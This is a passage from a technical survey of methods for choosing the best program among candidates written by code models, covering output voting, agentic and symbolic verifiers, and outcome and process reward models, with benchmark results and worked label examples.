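On hard contest problems, working out the right output for a test can be as difficult as solving the problem. Voting on outputs avoids this because it needs only test inputs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which every candidate runs on every input. On each input, every candidate in the largest group with matching outputs gets a vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins.

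The choice of inputs matters more than their number. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), 16 inputs from the official tests worked better than 64 random ones. Random inputs seldom include the rare cases where a plausible program fails.

One solution is to search mathematically, as in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The method first discards programs that fail the public examples. A symbolic execution engine then treats the input as an unknown, turns each path through two programs into equations, and uses a solver to look for an input on which the outputs differ. Programs that it cannot separate within a time limit go into the same group, and the method selects from the largest group. With ten candidates from each of seven models, this raised average accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 56.5% to 64.7%. The average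 ceiling was 70.4%, so the method recovered about 59% of the available gain, compared with 33% for CodeT. It also took less computing time in this setup, using about six seconds of processor time per problem, while writing CodeT's tests took over 90 seconds on a high-end graphics chip.

The agentic verifier of Ma and colleagues is a 30-billion-parameter model that searches for an input on which two candidate programs produce different outputs. Given the problem and both candidates, it reasons about them, runs code over several turns to see how they behave, and writes a small program that generates an input. It was first trained on about 60,000 successful sessions by a larger model. Reinforcement learning then gave it 1 point for a valid input on which the candidates' outputs differed, 0 for a valid input on which they matched, and −1 for an invalid input.

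These are the results for 64 candidates per problem from a 235-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | Random pick | General reward model | CodeT | CodeRM | Random inputs | Agentic verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 75.4% | 73.6% | 80.4% | 77.5% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 74.7% | 74.9% | 79.2% | 80.3% | 78.9% | 82.9% |
| OJBench | 37.1% | 34.9% | 40.6% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 48.6% |
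| ICPC-Eval | 23.6% | 22.0% | 27.4% | 27.1% | 29.7% | 31.2% |
| CodeForces | 39.7% | 34.4% | 46.9% | 45.1% | 45.4% | 50.9% |

The agentic verifier came first on all five benchmarks, and did so again when a 30-billion-parameter model wrote the candidates. Its lead over the best earlier method ranged from 0.8 to 4.4 points across the ten comparisons. Some of these leads amount to only two or three problems, because the CodeForces set has 64 problems and ICPC-Eval has 118, but winning all ten is unlikely to be luck. Training accounts for part of the lead. With 64 inputs per problem on LiveCodeBench, the trained verifier reached 82.4%, while an untrained 235-billion-parameter model in the same role reached 79.5%.

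The comparison was less even in the compute each method used. Every method had a budget of 512 tests or inputs per problem, but each of the verifier's inputs took a whole session of reasoning and running code. A random generator, once written, can produce inputs with almost no compute.

The general reward model in the table, which scores programs without running them, did worse than a random pick on four of the five benchmarks. Its makers did not build it specifically to judge whether code is correct, so this result is a reason for caution about off-the-shelf scorers more than about ORMs trained on test results.

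The verifier also exposed a wrong program that had passed a benchmark's full test suite. Full suites are the best standard available, but they don't prove that a program is correct. The problem asks for the best total score from repeatedly removing two neighboring numbers, where each removal scores the difference between them. On the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, two programs that had passed every official test gave different answers. One returned 159, which is correct. The other returned 167, which no sequence of legal removals can reach, because the program had paired numbers that never become neighbors.

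### How generated tests fail

The most obvious failure is a wrong expected output. Before CURE training, 28.6% of the tests that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for LiveCodeBench were correct, and training raised this to 57.7%. A wrong test does little damage if every candidate fails it, but it is harmful if a wrong program passes it and a correct program fails it. Chen and colleagues call such tests "toxic". The test that expects 5 from the list 5, 5, 3 is an example.

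A test can also be correct but useless because every candidate passes it, as with the public example 4, 1, 9. Rewarding a test writer only for correctness encourages such tests, since easy cases are the least likely to be wrong. CURE's reward therefore also counts the wrong programs that a test rejects.

Shared misreadings are harder to fix. If a model misunderstands the problem, it may write wrong programs that pass its own wrong tests. CodeT assumes that wrong programs rarely agree by chance, but a shared misreading can make them agree. One HumanEval problem requires sorting a list in a direction that depends on the sum of its first and last values. The top-ranked group of programs instead added up every value in the list, and the group that used the correct sum ranked lower. With one of the 2022 models, Chen and colleagues found 53 problems out of 164 on which the model had written a correct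 program that was not in the top group. They attributed about 80% of these to the model misunderstanding the problem, and the rest to causes such as ambiguous wording and missing corner cases.

CURE's formula shows why more tests don't solve this. If a program shares the test writer's misreading, b might be 90% instead of 9%. With a still at 36.5%, adding tests would help only if more than 59% of them were correct.

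Discarding suspicious tests has the same limitation. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a pipeline that applies CodeT's agreement rule to the tests, keeping only those that candidate programs support. This can remove isolated errors, but if the programs and tests share a misreading of the task, the programs would support the faulty tests and the pipeline would keep them.

Public examples help because they come from outside the model. When Cho and colleagues skipped them on LiveCodeBench, the number of cases in which the largest group was mostly wrong rose from 78 to 151. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points on LiveCodeBench and 4.4 on HumanEval+, which would leave their symbolic search method slightly behind CodeT on both benchmarks.

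### When a learned score still helps

The results of Orlanski and colleagues show most clearly what a learned score adds after quick tests have run. The table gives the change in best-of-64, in percentage points, from using the 1.5-billion-parameter ORM's ranking instead of voting to choose among the programs that remain after ten tests.

| Model that wrote the programs | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP |
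|---|---|---|---|
| 500M | +0.50 | +0.79 | +1.72 |
| 1.5B | +0.02 | −0.45 | +0.81 |
| 3B | +0.88 | +1.79 | +0.14 |
| 7B | +0.94 | −2.41 | +0.51 |
| 14B | +2.27 | −0.74 | −1.25 |

On CodeContests, the ORM never did worse than the vote, and it helped most with the strongest model. On the two sets of short functions, it did worse than the vote when the 14-billion-parameter model wrote the programs. Room for improvement does not explain the difference. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the vote after ten tests was about 3.5 points below the ceiling on both CodeContests and HumanEval, but the ORM improved the result on CodeContests and worsened it on HumanEval.

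Two other differences probably matter. The ORM had trained on CodeContests problems but not on HumanEval. The vote was much weaker on CodeContests, where about 127 of the 128 programs for each problem were distinct, so voting on the text was close to picking a surviving program at random. On HumanEval only about 101 were distinct, so the repeats gave the vote some information. A vote on outputs would be a stronger baseline on both benchmarks, but the study did not test the ORM against one.

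The practical rule is to run every trustworthy test first. A learned score is worth adding if many wrong programs pass those tests, voting gives no clear winner, and the scorer has trained on similar problems. On contest problems, it may then add one or two points. For short functions from a capable model, voting is the safer default unless the scorer has done better when both chose among the same passing programs.

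## Training an outcome reward model on finished programs

Training an ORM moves the running of tests from selection time to training time. A developer runs many programs on trusted tests once, and the model learns to predict the results for programs that nobody has run. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect programming problems with trusted tests.
2. Sample several programs for each problem.
3. Run every program on the tests and label it correct or wrong.
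4. Turn the labels into training examples, either single programs or pairs of one correct and one wrong program for the same problem.
5. Replace the layer of a language model that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train the model on the examples.

The trained ORM can then score new candidates for best-of-N.

The fourth step discards many problems, because a problem yields pairs only if some of its programs pass and others fail. When Orlanski and colleagues sampled 128 programs for each CodeContests training problem, only 36% of the problems had at least one passing program.

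### Learning from single programs or from pairs

Write r for the raw number that the model outputs, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Binary cross-entropy, the loss given earlier for discriminative scorers, takes σ(r) as the score, so a correct program costs −log σ(r) and a wrong one −log(1 − σ(r)). The Bradley–Terry loss, which comes from a 1952 method for ranking by paired comparisons, uses a correct program with score r⁺ and a wrong one with score r⁻:

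loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻).

Take program A, a correct solution to the second-largest-value problem, and program F, which fails on negative numbers.

| Score of A | Score of F | Cross-entropy, both programs | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.13 + 1.46 = 1.59 | 0.37 |
| 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.01 + 4.21 = 4.22 | 0.37 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.26 + 2.13 = 2.39 | 1.17 |

The first two rows have the same ranking and the same Bradley–Terry loss. Cross-entropy is much higher in the second row because the model assigns a high probability to the faulty program working. In the third row the ranking is wrong, and the Bradley–Terry loss triples.

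The pairwise loss suits best-of-N, which only compares programs for the same problem. Cross-entropy also rewards a model for recognising easy problems, which doesn't help it choose among candidates for the same problem. But Bradley–Terry scores are only meaningful relative to each other. Adding 3 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of zero doesn't mean a 50% chance of being correct, and a developer who wants to reject bad candidates has to find a threshold by experiment.

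A generative ORM keeps the layer that predicts words. In the simplest version, the developer asks the model whether the program is correct and computes the score from the probabilities that the next word is "Yes" or "No". If "Yes" has probability 0.30 and "No" has 0.10, the score is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. This equals σ(r) with r = log(0.30/0.10), so the generative scorer works like a discriminative one. Both need only one pass through the network. Alternatively, the model can write out its reasoning before the verdict, perhaps tracing the program on a sample input. This adds hundreds of words per candidate, and the score varies with the reasoning sampled.

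### How CodeScaler learned

CodeScaler, an 8-billion-parameter ORM from February 2026, is a good example of the procedure. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (*CODESCALER*, 2026) started from DeepCoder, a collection of 24,000 problems, each with at least five tests and an official solution that passes them all.

Zhu and colleagues collected the programs while training Qwen3-8B-Base on the DeepCoder problems by reinforcement learning for 250 steps, sampling eight programs at a time for each problem. The model improved during training, so its programs varied widely in quality. The team discarded the programs from the first 100 steps and formed 52,574 pairs from the rest. In each pair, one program passes all the tests and the other fails at least one.

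The training data also included mismatched programs as negatives for about 30% of the samples. A mismatched program is a solution to some other problem, so it may be good code that is irrelevant to the question. Adding these examples raised the ORM's AUC from 0.911 to 0.990 on a test set that included mismatched programs. They protect against a model that learns to get rewards with irrelevant code. They probably matter less for best-of-N, where every candidate is an attempt at the same problem.

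Training started from SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model of the same size, and made three passes over the data with the Bradley–Terry loss.

### Which programs count as correct

An earlier ORM, AceCodeRM, used a looser rule for pairing programs. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) paired two programs if the better one passed more than 80% of the tests, the worse one passed at least one test, and their pass rates differed by more than 40 percentage points. They left out programs that passed no tests because many of these had failed due to a small syntax error or a missing package.

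With the four lists used earlier for the second-largest-value problem as tests, programs A, B and C pass all four, G passes three, D, E and F pass two, and H passes one. The strict rule gives 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. The AceCodeRM rule gives 12, because it drops the three pairs that compare G with A, B or C. Those are the pairs that would train the model to detect a missing check for short lists. The AceCodeRM rule can also reward faulty code, since its problems have about 16 tests each and a program that fails three of 16 still passes 81%.

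Zhu and colleagues compared their strict labels with a version that counted any pass rate above 70% as correct, which would include G. In best-of-8 selection, the strict version averaged 42.9% across four benchmarks and the looser one 42.4%, with the strict version ahead on all four. But that half-point difference is smaller than the variation Orlanski and colleagues found between training runs that differed only in their random seed. A stronger reason to use strict labels is that the hardest part of selection is rejecting programs that almost work, and a loose rule either leaves those programs out of training or labels them correct.

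### CodeScaler against generated tests and other reward models

Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler with CURE, which selects programs using generated tests. They took eight candidates per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CURE, and gave CURE eight tests per problem.

On LiveCodeBench, CURE solved 43.6% of the problems, CodeScaler 41.3% and SkyworkRM 37.7%. Zhu and colleagues describe CodeScaler as comparable to CURE, though it is 2.3 points behind on this benchmark. Across four benchmarks (LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and a set of Codeforces problems), SkyworkRM averaged 41.2% and AceCodeRM 40.5%. The paper gives CodeScaler's average as 42.9% in one place and 44.2% in another, so its lead over SkyworkRM is either 1.7 or 3.0 points.

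The comparison with SkyworkRM is more informative, because CodeScaler is SkyworkRM after further training on code. CodeScaler's lead over AceCodeRM is harder to interpret, because the two models differ in both their starting networks and their labels. Zeng and colleagues found that the starting network matters a great deal. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as the base of AceCodeRM raised its best-of-16 average by 6.1 points on programs from Llama-3.1-8B.

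CodeScaler also led on CodeContests when models from other families wrote the programs:

| Model that wrote the programs | Pass@1 | SkyworkRM | AceCodeRM | CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 18.4% | 21.8% | 23.9% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 19.7% | 20.1% | 21.8% |

This test has 239 problems, so CodeScaler's lead over AceCodeRM is three problems in the first row and four in the second. The gains over pass@1 are much larger, about six or seven points.

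CodeScaler's clearest advantage over CURE is speed. On 467 Codeforces problems with one A100 GPU, CURE took 979 seconds to write its tests and 517 seconds to run them, or 3.20 seconds per problem. CodeScaler took 146 seconds, or 0.31 per problem. This makes choosing a program about ten times faster, but the figures exclude the time spent writing the candidates. If writing eight candidates took ten seconds, the user's total wait would fall by 22%, from 13.2 to 10.3 seconds.

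AceCodeRM's own evaluation gives a better idea of how much of the possible gain an ORM misses, because Zeng and colleagues also report the ceiling, the success rate that perfect selection would reach. Averaged over nine benchmark scores, choosing among 64 programs from Llama-3.1-8B raised the success rate from 36.4% to 49.3%. The ceiling was 72.3%, so AceCodeRM recovered 36% of the available gain. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate rose from 51.0% to 57.8% against a ceiling of 78.9%, so it recovered 24%.

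Part of that gain was available without a reward model. In greedy decoding, a model writes one program by always taking its most likely next token, and this program usually beats a random sample. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 55.2% with greedy decoding, which cuts AceCodeRM's advantage to 2.6 points. On HumanEval+, greedy decoding scored 86.0%, while the ORM's choice among 64 programs scored 85.4%.

### The first code rankers

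Inala, Wang and colleagues introduced CodeRanker in *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (2022) for cases where running candidate programs is impractical. The user may have no tests, the project may be unfinished or lack its dependencies, and unknown code may delete files. They sampled 100 programs for each training problem in APPS, a collection of contest and interview problems, ran them all, and trained a 125-million-parameter model on the results with cross-entropy loss.

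Some versions of CodeRanker predicted more than whether a program would pass or fail. One distinguished crashes from wrong outputs, and others predicted the type of error or the line that caused it. These versions generally ranked programs better than the pass/fail version did, especially for weak code models, whose programs are nearly all wrong.

On HumanEval, CodeRanker raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 26.3% to 32.3%. Perfect selection would have reached 88.4%, so CodeRanker achieved about a tenth of the possible gain. The share of chosen programs that ran without crashing rose more, from 77.0% to 86.6%. CodeRanker was better at spotting crashes than wrong answers, though crashes are also the easiest failures to find by briefly running the program.

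The successor, RankEF, also learned from error messages. In *Sifting through the Chaff*, Sun, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained one network both to classify a program and to write out what happened when it ran. For a crash, the target text gives the line, the message and the error type. For a wrong answer, it gives the input, the expected output and the actual output. The loss weights classification at 0.1 and writing at 0.9. RankEF selects programs using only the classifier, so it doesn't need to run the candidates either.

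Sun and colleagues retrained CodeRanker on the same 770-million-parameter base as RankEF and compared the two on programs from nine models. On APPS problems that the code model had solved at least once in 100 tries, RankEF's success rate was 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points higher than CodeRanker's, an average relative gain of 31%. With programs from the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, a random choice succeeded 15.0% of the time, CodeRanker 18.0% and RankEF 23.1%. A perfect ranker would succeed on all of these problems, so RankEF achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain over random choice.

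### Wrong labels

An ORM learns to accept any program that passes its tests, including wrong programs that the tests fail to catch. Zhu and colleagues give an example from rStarCoder, a dataset of synthetic problems. The task is to count the ways to plant a flowerbed so that it contains exactly n successive flowers of the same type, for n up to 30, but the tests stop at n = 9. A program that tries every arrangement passes them all, taking tens of thousands of steps on the largest. At n = 30 it would need more than 10¹⁷ steps, too many to finish in practice. Larger tests are probably missing because rStarCoder keeps only tests on which most model-written solutions agree, which tends to remove the hardest ones.

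One remedy is to filter the tests. For AceCodeRM, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 20 tests for each question. A stronger code model then wrote a solution, and Zeng and colleagues deleted every test that the solution failed and every question left with fewer than five tests. In best-of-16, the filter improved the average score by 2.5 points on programs from Llama-3.1-8B and by 1.0 on programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The Qwen average rose despite a 3.0-point fall on HumanEval+.

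Another option is to use only problems with verified tests. Zhu and colleagues trained a second version of CodeScaler on programs for KodCode problems, whose tests were written by a model, and used both versions as rewards in reinforcement learning. The code model trained with the verified-data version scored higher, by 0.7 points on LiveCodeBench, 2.6 on CodeContests and 4.4 on Codeforces. This supports using verified data for rewards, but it is only indirect evidence about selection, since two scorers can select programs equally well but give very different results as rewards.

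### Programs from an unfamiliar model

Different code models make different mistakes, so an ORM trained on one model's programs can be less accurate on another's. Inala and colleagues trained separate rankers on programs from four models and tested each ranker on programs from all four. For each model, the ranker trained on its own programs worked best, and rankers trained on programs from a model of very different size worked worst.

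Combining the training programs from all four models gave the best results overall. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the larger amount of data. When Inala and colleagues cut the combined set to the size of a single model's set, training on it usually gave slightly worse results than training on the matching model's programs alone. This suggests adding other models' programs to the matching model's programs rather than replacing them.

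More recent ORMs transfer better than this suggests. CodeScaler was trained on programs from a Qwen model, yet it also produced gains on DeepSeek and Llama programs. The 1.5-billion-parameter ORM of Orlanski and colleagues was trained only on programs from a 7-billion-parameter model. On CodeContests, it reached 40% of the ceiling with programs from a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 31% with programs from the 7-billion-parameter model. This is an easier test, however, because both code models belong to the same family.

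### Plausible code that doesn't work

Zhu and colleagues examined CodeScaler's mistakes on its training problems. Top-ranked programs that were wrong were on average 28% longer than those that were correct, and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. They conclude that CodeScaler's scores partly reflect length rather than quality. Problem difficulty may explain some of this, because harder problems need longer programs and lead to more errors.

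That objection doesn't apply to one of their cases, because both programs were written for the same problem. A string represents a row of balls, with 1 for black and 0 for white, and the task is to find the fewest swaps of neighbors that move all the black balls to the right. The correct program goes from left to right and, for each white ball, adds the number of black balls already passed. The wrong program goes from right to left, so it counts the swaps needed to move the black balls to the left. CodeScaler scored the correct program 3.97 and the wrong one, which is more than twice as long, 7.53. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference means 97% confidence in the wrong program.

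RankEF's lead over CodeRanker suggests that richer training labels help with such errors, but running the program is more reliable. On the string 01, where the balls are already in order, the wrong program returns 1 instead of 0. A quick test also catches many of the one-character bugs in programs that ORMs rank too high.

### What an ORM costs

Collecting the labels can take as much work as the training. For AceCodeRM, Zeng and colleagues sampled 16 programs for each of 87,000 questions, about 1.4 million in all. Labeling them takes about 22 million test runs, at roughly 16 tests per program. About 47,000 questions produced at least one usable pair, for about 300,000 pairs in total. Training the 7-billion-parameter version took 24 hours on eight A100 chips. CodeScaler's programs and labels were by-products of reinforcement learning, so collecting them takes little extra work for a team already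 training a code model that way. Smaller ORMs need much less hardware. Orlanski and colleagues trained theirs on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card.

Longer programs take longer to score. On one such card, the 1.5-billion-parameter ORM scored 133 of the short MBPP programs per second, about six times its rate on CodeContests. At the cloud prices that Orlanski and colleagues list, scoring 100,000 CodeContests programs with the ORM alone would cost between $3.70 and $7.13, more than staged verification would cost.

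An ORM used alone therefore saves money only when running even a few tests is expensive, for instance because each candidate needs its own software environment. Coding agents often work in such settings, so Shum and colleagues built SWE-RM to score their work without running tests. A smaller ORM also costs less to run, but it can choose programs less well than a general-purpose reward model. In best-of-8 selection, the versions of CodeScaler with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters averaged 38.2% and 39.8%, while the general-purpose SkyworkRM averaged 41.2%.

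## Training a process reward model for code

To label programs for an ORM, a developer runs each finished program on its tests. A PRM needs a label for every step, and tests can't check an unfinished program. The developer therefore has to decide what counts as a step, where the step labels come from, and how to combine the step scores into the single score that best-of-N needs.

Few process reward models for code are available. In *Keep the Lineages Alive*, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) looked for an open-weight reward model that could score unfinished functions. Most of the code reward models they found were ORMs, and only two scored steps. Neither had a declared license, and one scores the actions of coding agents rather than parts of a function. For their experiment on unfinished code, they used a PRM trained on mathematics instead.

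### What counts as a step

A line in a worked math solution usually gives a result that a reader can check immediately, such as the price of three apples. A line of code gives an instruction, and whether it is right depends on the rest of the program. For example, the second line of program F, from the second-largest-value problem, sets two running values to 0. This breaks the function on negative numbers, but only because later lines compare every element with those values. Plans for code have a similar problem. *CodePRM* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a plan deals with abstract choices, such as which algorithm or data structure to use, so it is hard to trace a failed test to one sentence of the plan.

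Running the unfinished program doesn't help much. F has eight lines, so it has seven unfinished prefixes. Four end with a line such as `for x in xs:`, which must have an indented line after it, so Python rejects them. The other three run but return None for every list, because the function has no return line yet. None happens to be the right answer for a one-element list, so these three prefixes pass a test that the finished program fails.

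Researchers have tried steps of several sizes:

| Step | Example for the second-largest value | What remains unknown after the step |
|---|---|---|
| A line | `first = second = 0` | Whether later lines make up for it |
| A function | A helper that removes duplicates | Whether the other functions use it properly |
| A sentence of plan | "Keep the two largest values seen so far" | Whether the code follows the plan |
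| A round of writing and running code | A full draft and its result on the public example | How the draft behaves on other inputs |

Treating each line as a step is the easiest way to split a program, and it lets the code model write as it normally does. This suits short programs, such as those for the introductory problems of MBPP, which averaged seven lines in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Zhang and colleagues object that longer programs can have hundreds of lines, so labeling and scoring them all takes a lot of work.

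A line break may also be a poor place to end a step and judge it. In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured the probability a model gave to each token it wrote, and found that its confidence was particularly high at line breaks, where little is left to decide. They therefore end a step wherever the model was least certain, at about 2% of tokens. In program F, such a point might fall just before the 0 in `first = second = 0`, where the model could have written None instead. In best-of-N tests on contest problems, a PRM trained on these steps held up better than an ORM as the number of candidates grew.

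Treating each function as a step gives fewer steps, each with a purpose a reader can name. But a model asked for a short program often writes a single function, so the prompt has to ask for several. Any gain may then come partly from the change in the programs rather than from the scorer.

### CodePRM and the use of test results

CodePRM scores each sentence of a plan, which Li and colleagues call a thought. They built its training data by tree search. A model writes several possible first thoughts for a problem, then several continuations of each, and at various points turns the plan so far into a program. A thought's label is the average share of hidden tests passed by all the programs that descend from it. If a thought leads to three programs that pass 52%, 0% and 10% of the tests, its label is 0.21.

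The trained model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 600 APPS problems. It takes as input the plan, the finished program, and the results of running the program on the public tests, including any error messages, and then scores each thought. The program and test results seem to be essential. When Li and colleagues trained a PRM in the usual way, on thoughts alone with labels of 0 or 1, it chose programs no better than random scores did. That PRM differed from CodePRM in both its input and its labels, but in a separate experiment the type of label made little difference to the share of problems solved, so the input is the more likely cause.

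The gains were large. On APPS, with up to 16 programs per problem from GPT-4o-mini and 100 problems at each level, the numbers solved were:

| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 35 | 29 | 16 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, a general PRM | 38 | 35 | 17 |
| CodePRM | 54 | 52 | 23 |

Skywork-PRM had no access to test results, and the comparison did not include a selector that simply discards programs that fail the public tests. Some of CodePRM's lead probably comes from the test results. General models without special training also chose better when Li and colleagues gave them the program and its results, although CodePRM remained ahead.

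Zhang and colleagues object that CodePRM is not a PRM in the standard sense, because it needs the results of running the code and so cannot score an unfinished program. In principle, this does not matter for best-of-N, where every candidate is finished. But CodePRM cannot be used to stop bad candidates early, or where running code is impractical.

A still larger step is a whole round of writing a program, running it and reasoning about the result. *Reasoning Through Execution* (2024) finds that rewards computed after such a round are more effective than scores for single lines, because scoring a single line means judging an incomplete thought with little information. The paper also questions whether code needs a trained PRM at all. However, each step of this size contains a complete program, so scoring it is close to what a selector with access to tests already does.

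### Where the labels come from

Human labels set the standard in mathematics, but for code, each label would need a programmer who can follow the algorithm. For *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of sound and flawed reasoning behind LiveCodeBench solutions. GPT-4o filtered the examples, and two of the researchers checked what was left. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But this effort produced only 219 pairs, enough for a benchmark and far too few to train a PRM.

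A second language model can act as judge and label the steps instead. This is cheap, but the PRM learns whatever mistakes the judge makes.

A *Monte Carlo label* takes its information from tests. The developer gives a model the unfinished program, has it write the rest several times, runs every completed version and records the share that pass. If 3 of 8 completions pass, the label is 3/8 = 0.375. Its standard error is

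√(0.375 × 0.625 / 8) ≈ 0.17,

so the true chance of success could easily be 0.2 or 0.55. Halving the error takes four times as many completions. With eight completions for each line, a seven-line program needs 56 completions, or 48 if the developer just runs the finished program instead of trying to extend it. An ORM needs one label for the same program.

The best comparison of the three kinds of label comes from mathematics. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports results for PRMs trained on each:

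| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding the first mistake | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The third column gives the average ProcessBench score, and the last gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks. Human labels were by far the best for finding mistakes, even with less than a third of the data, but they gave no advantage in choosing among answers. None of the three PRMs beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. For a developer who only wants to choose among finished candidates, these results are a reason not to pay for human labels, at least until someone shows that the labels help with code.

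The same study combined the two noisy sources of labels by keeping a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels placed the first mistake at the same step. This filter kept about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on that part found mistakes about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

#### Reducing the cost

A developer can generate fewer completions by using hard labels instead of soft ones. A *soft* label is the share of a prefix's completions that pass, such as 0.375. A *hard* label is 1 if any completion passes and 0 if none does. With hard labels, the developer doesn't have to test every prefix. If a prefix can lead to a working program, every shorter prefix of it can too, so the developer only needs to find the shortest prefix with no passing completion.

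*Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses binary search to find where a program goes wrong, sampling up to 20 completions for each prefix it checks. In the paper's five-line example, the search starts in the middle, at line 3. One of the completions passes, so lines 1 to 3 get the label "correct". The search then tries line 4, where every completion fails, so lines 4 and 5 get the label "incorrect". Labelling the five lines took two checks. A seven-line program takes three, and a hundred-line program takes at most seven.

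Hard labels depend on how many completions are sampled from each prefix. Suppose a prefix has a 5% chance of leading to a working program. The chance that at least one completion passes is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, with eight completions, and 64% with twenty. The same prefix would usually be labeled incorrect in a dataset that used eight and correct in one that used twenty. An unlucky result in the middle of a binary search also mislabels every line that follows.

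*AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou et al., 2024) labels steps without completions. It trains an ORM to predict the final result after every step, and labels a step and everything after it as wrong if the step lowers the prediction by more than half. For example, if the predictions after three steps are 0.80, 0.76 and 0.30, the third step counts as wrong because it lowers the prediction by 61%. In math solutions, this rule found 90% of calculation errors with a precision of 85%. Lu and colleagues did not test it on code, where it could label a bug only if the ORM detected it, and the bugs that ORMs miss are the most important ones to include in a PRM's training data. Ye et al. (2025) get line labels for code by altering programs and running them.

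A PRM's step scores are still somewhat noisy after training. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a PRM for the related task of writing tests that expose bugs. The PRM scores the reasoning steps that lead to a test, and its judgments matched human-verified labels on 77.1% of steps.

### Correct so far, or likely to end well

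The label sources differ in what they measure. A human who marks mistakes judges whether a step is correct, while a Monte Carlo label estimates whether the program will end up correct, given what the model has written so far. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reserves the name PRM for models that judge whether steps are correct and calls those that predict future success *value models*, a term from reinforcement learning.

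Program F shows how much the two can differ. A careful reader would mark `first = second = 0` as a mistake, but a model that continues from this line can still write a correct function. It could ignore both variables, remove the duplicates, sort the list and return the next-to-last value if there is one. If 3 of 8 completions are correct, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is "correct".

A correct step can also be labeled 0. A model may begin a difficult algorithm with a correct first function and then fail to finish it in all eight attempts. The label then reflects the weakness of the model that wrote the completions. Completions from a stronger model would have given the same function a higher label.

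Fan and colleagues found finished programs with sound reasoning that failed because of a small coding slip, such as a missing import, and others with flawed reasoning that happened to pass the tests. Dai and colleagues expect flawed reasoning to succeed less often in code than in mathematics, because a wrong program seldom passes several tests, while bad reasoning can more easily reach the right number. They conclude that checking intermediate steps matters less for code, and use their PRM to provide rewards during training instead of to verify answers.

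The goal of best-of-N selection is to find a program that works, and a correct program with an odd third line is still correct. If a value model were perfect, its score for the finished program would be enough to choose, and its scores for earlier prefixes would add nothing. Step scores can help selection only because real scorers are imperfect. Combining them can average out some of the errors, and training on them can teach the model more than whole-program labels do.

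### How FunPRM works

Zhang and colleagues treat functions as steps in their model, FunPRM, and try to correct its Monte Carlo labels. An earlier paper, *DreamPRM-Code* (2025), describes the same two ideas.

The method begins by prompting the code model to move repeated operations and self-contained calculations into separate functions, write the main function before the helpers, and define every function at the top level. Each function must begin with a docstring, a short description of what it does. In a program that finds the median of two sorted arrays, for example, the main function uses binary search to find where to divide them. One helper fetches the four values on either side of the division, and another checks whether the division is right.

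Because the main function comes first, it calls helpers that don't exist yet. The first prefix therefore does not work when run, so the scorer has to rate the strategy from the main function's code and docstring.

The scorer is a generative model with 7 billion parameters. After each function, it takes the problem and all the code so far as input and outputs a plus or a minus, without writing out any reasoning. The score comes from the probabilities of these two outputs, as with "Yes" and "No" in other generative scorers. A program with three functions gets three scores, and FunPRM ranks programs by their mean score.

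Zhang and colleagues collected training programs from three code models on 601 LiveCodeBench problems and 800 BigCodeBench problems. One of these models, Qwen3-Coder-30B, also wrote the completions for the Monte Carlo labels, which makes the labels biased as well as noisy. Some of the programs came from o4-mini, a stronger model, and a promising start by o4-mini gets a low label if Qwen3-Coder can't finish it.

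#### Correcting the labels

The correction relies on the fact that tests give much cleaner labels for finished programs than completions give for prefixes. Each prefix has its own adjustable correction, which starts from the Monte Carlo label and can move it up or down, within the range from 0 to 1. Write φ for the scorer's weights, f for its scores, L for the loss and η for the learning rate. Training repeats three operations:

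1. Take one training step on the prefixes, using the corrected labels: φ′ = φ − η ∇L(f(prefixes), corrected labels).
2. Score the finished programs with the new weights φ′, and compute the loss against their test results: L(f′(finished programs), test results).
3. Adjust each correction in the direction that would have made this second loss smaller.

A small example shows how the third operation can improve a label. Imagine a scorer with a single weight, 0.5, which it gives as its score for everything. A prefix has the label 0.375, and the finished program it belongs to passes all its tests, so its label is 1. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, one training step moves the weight to

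0.5 − 0.1 × 2 × (0.5 − 0.375) = 0.475.

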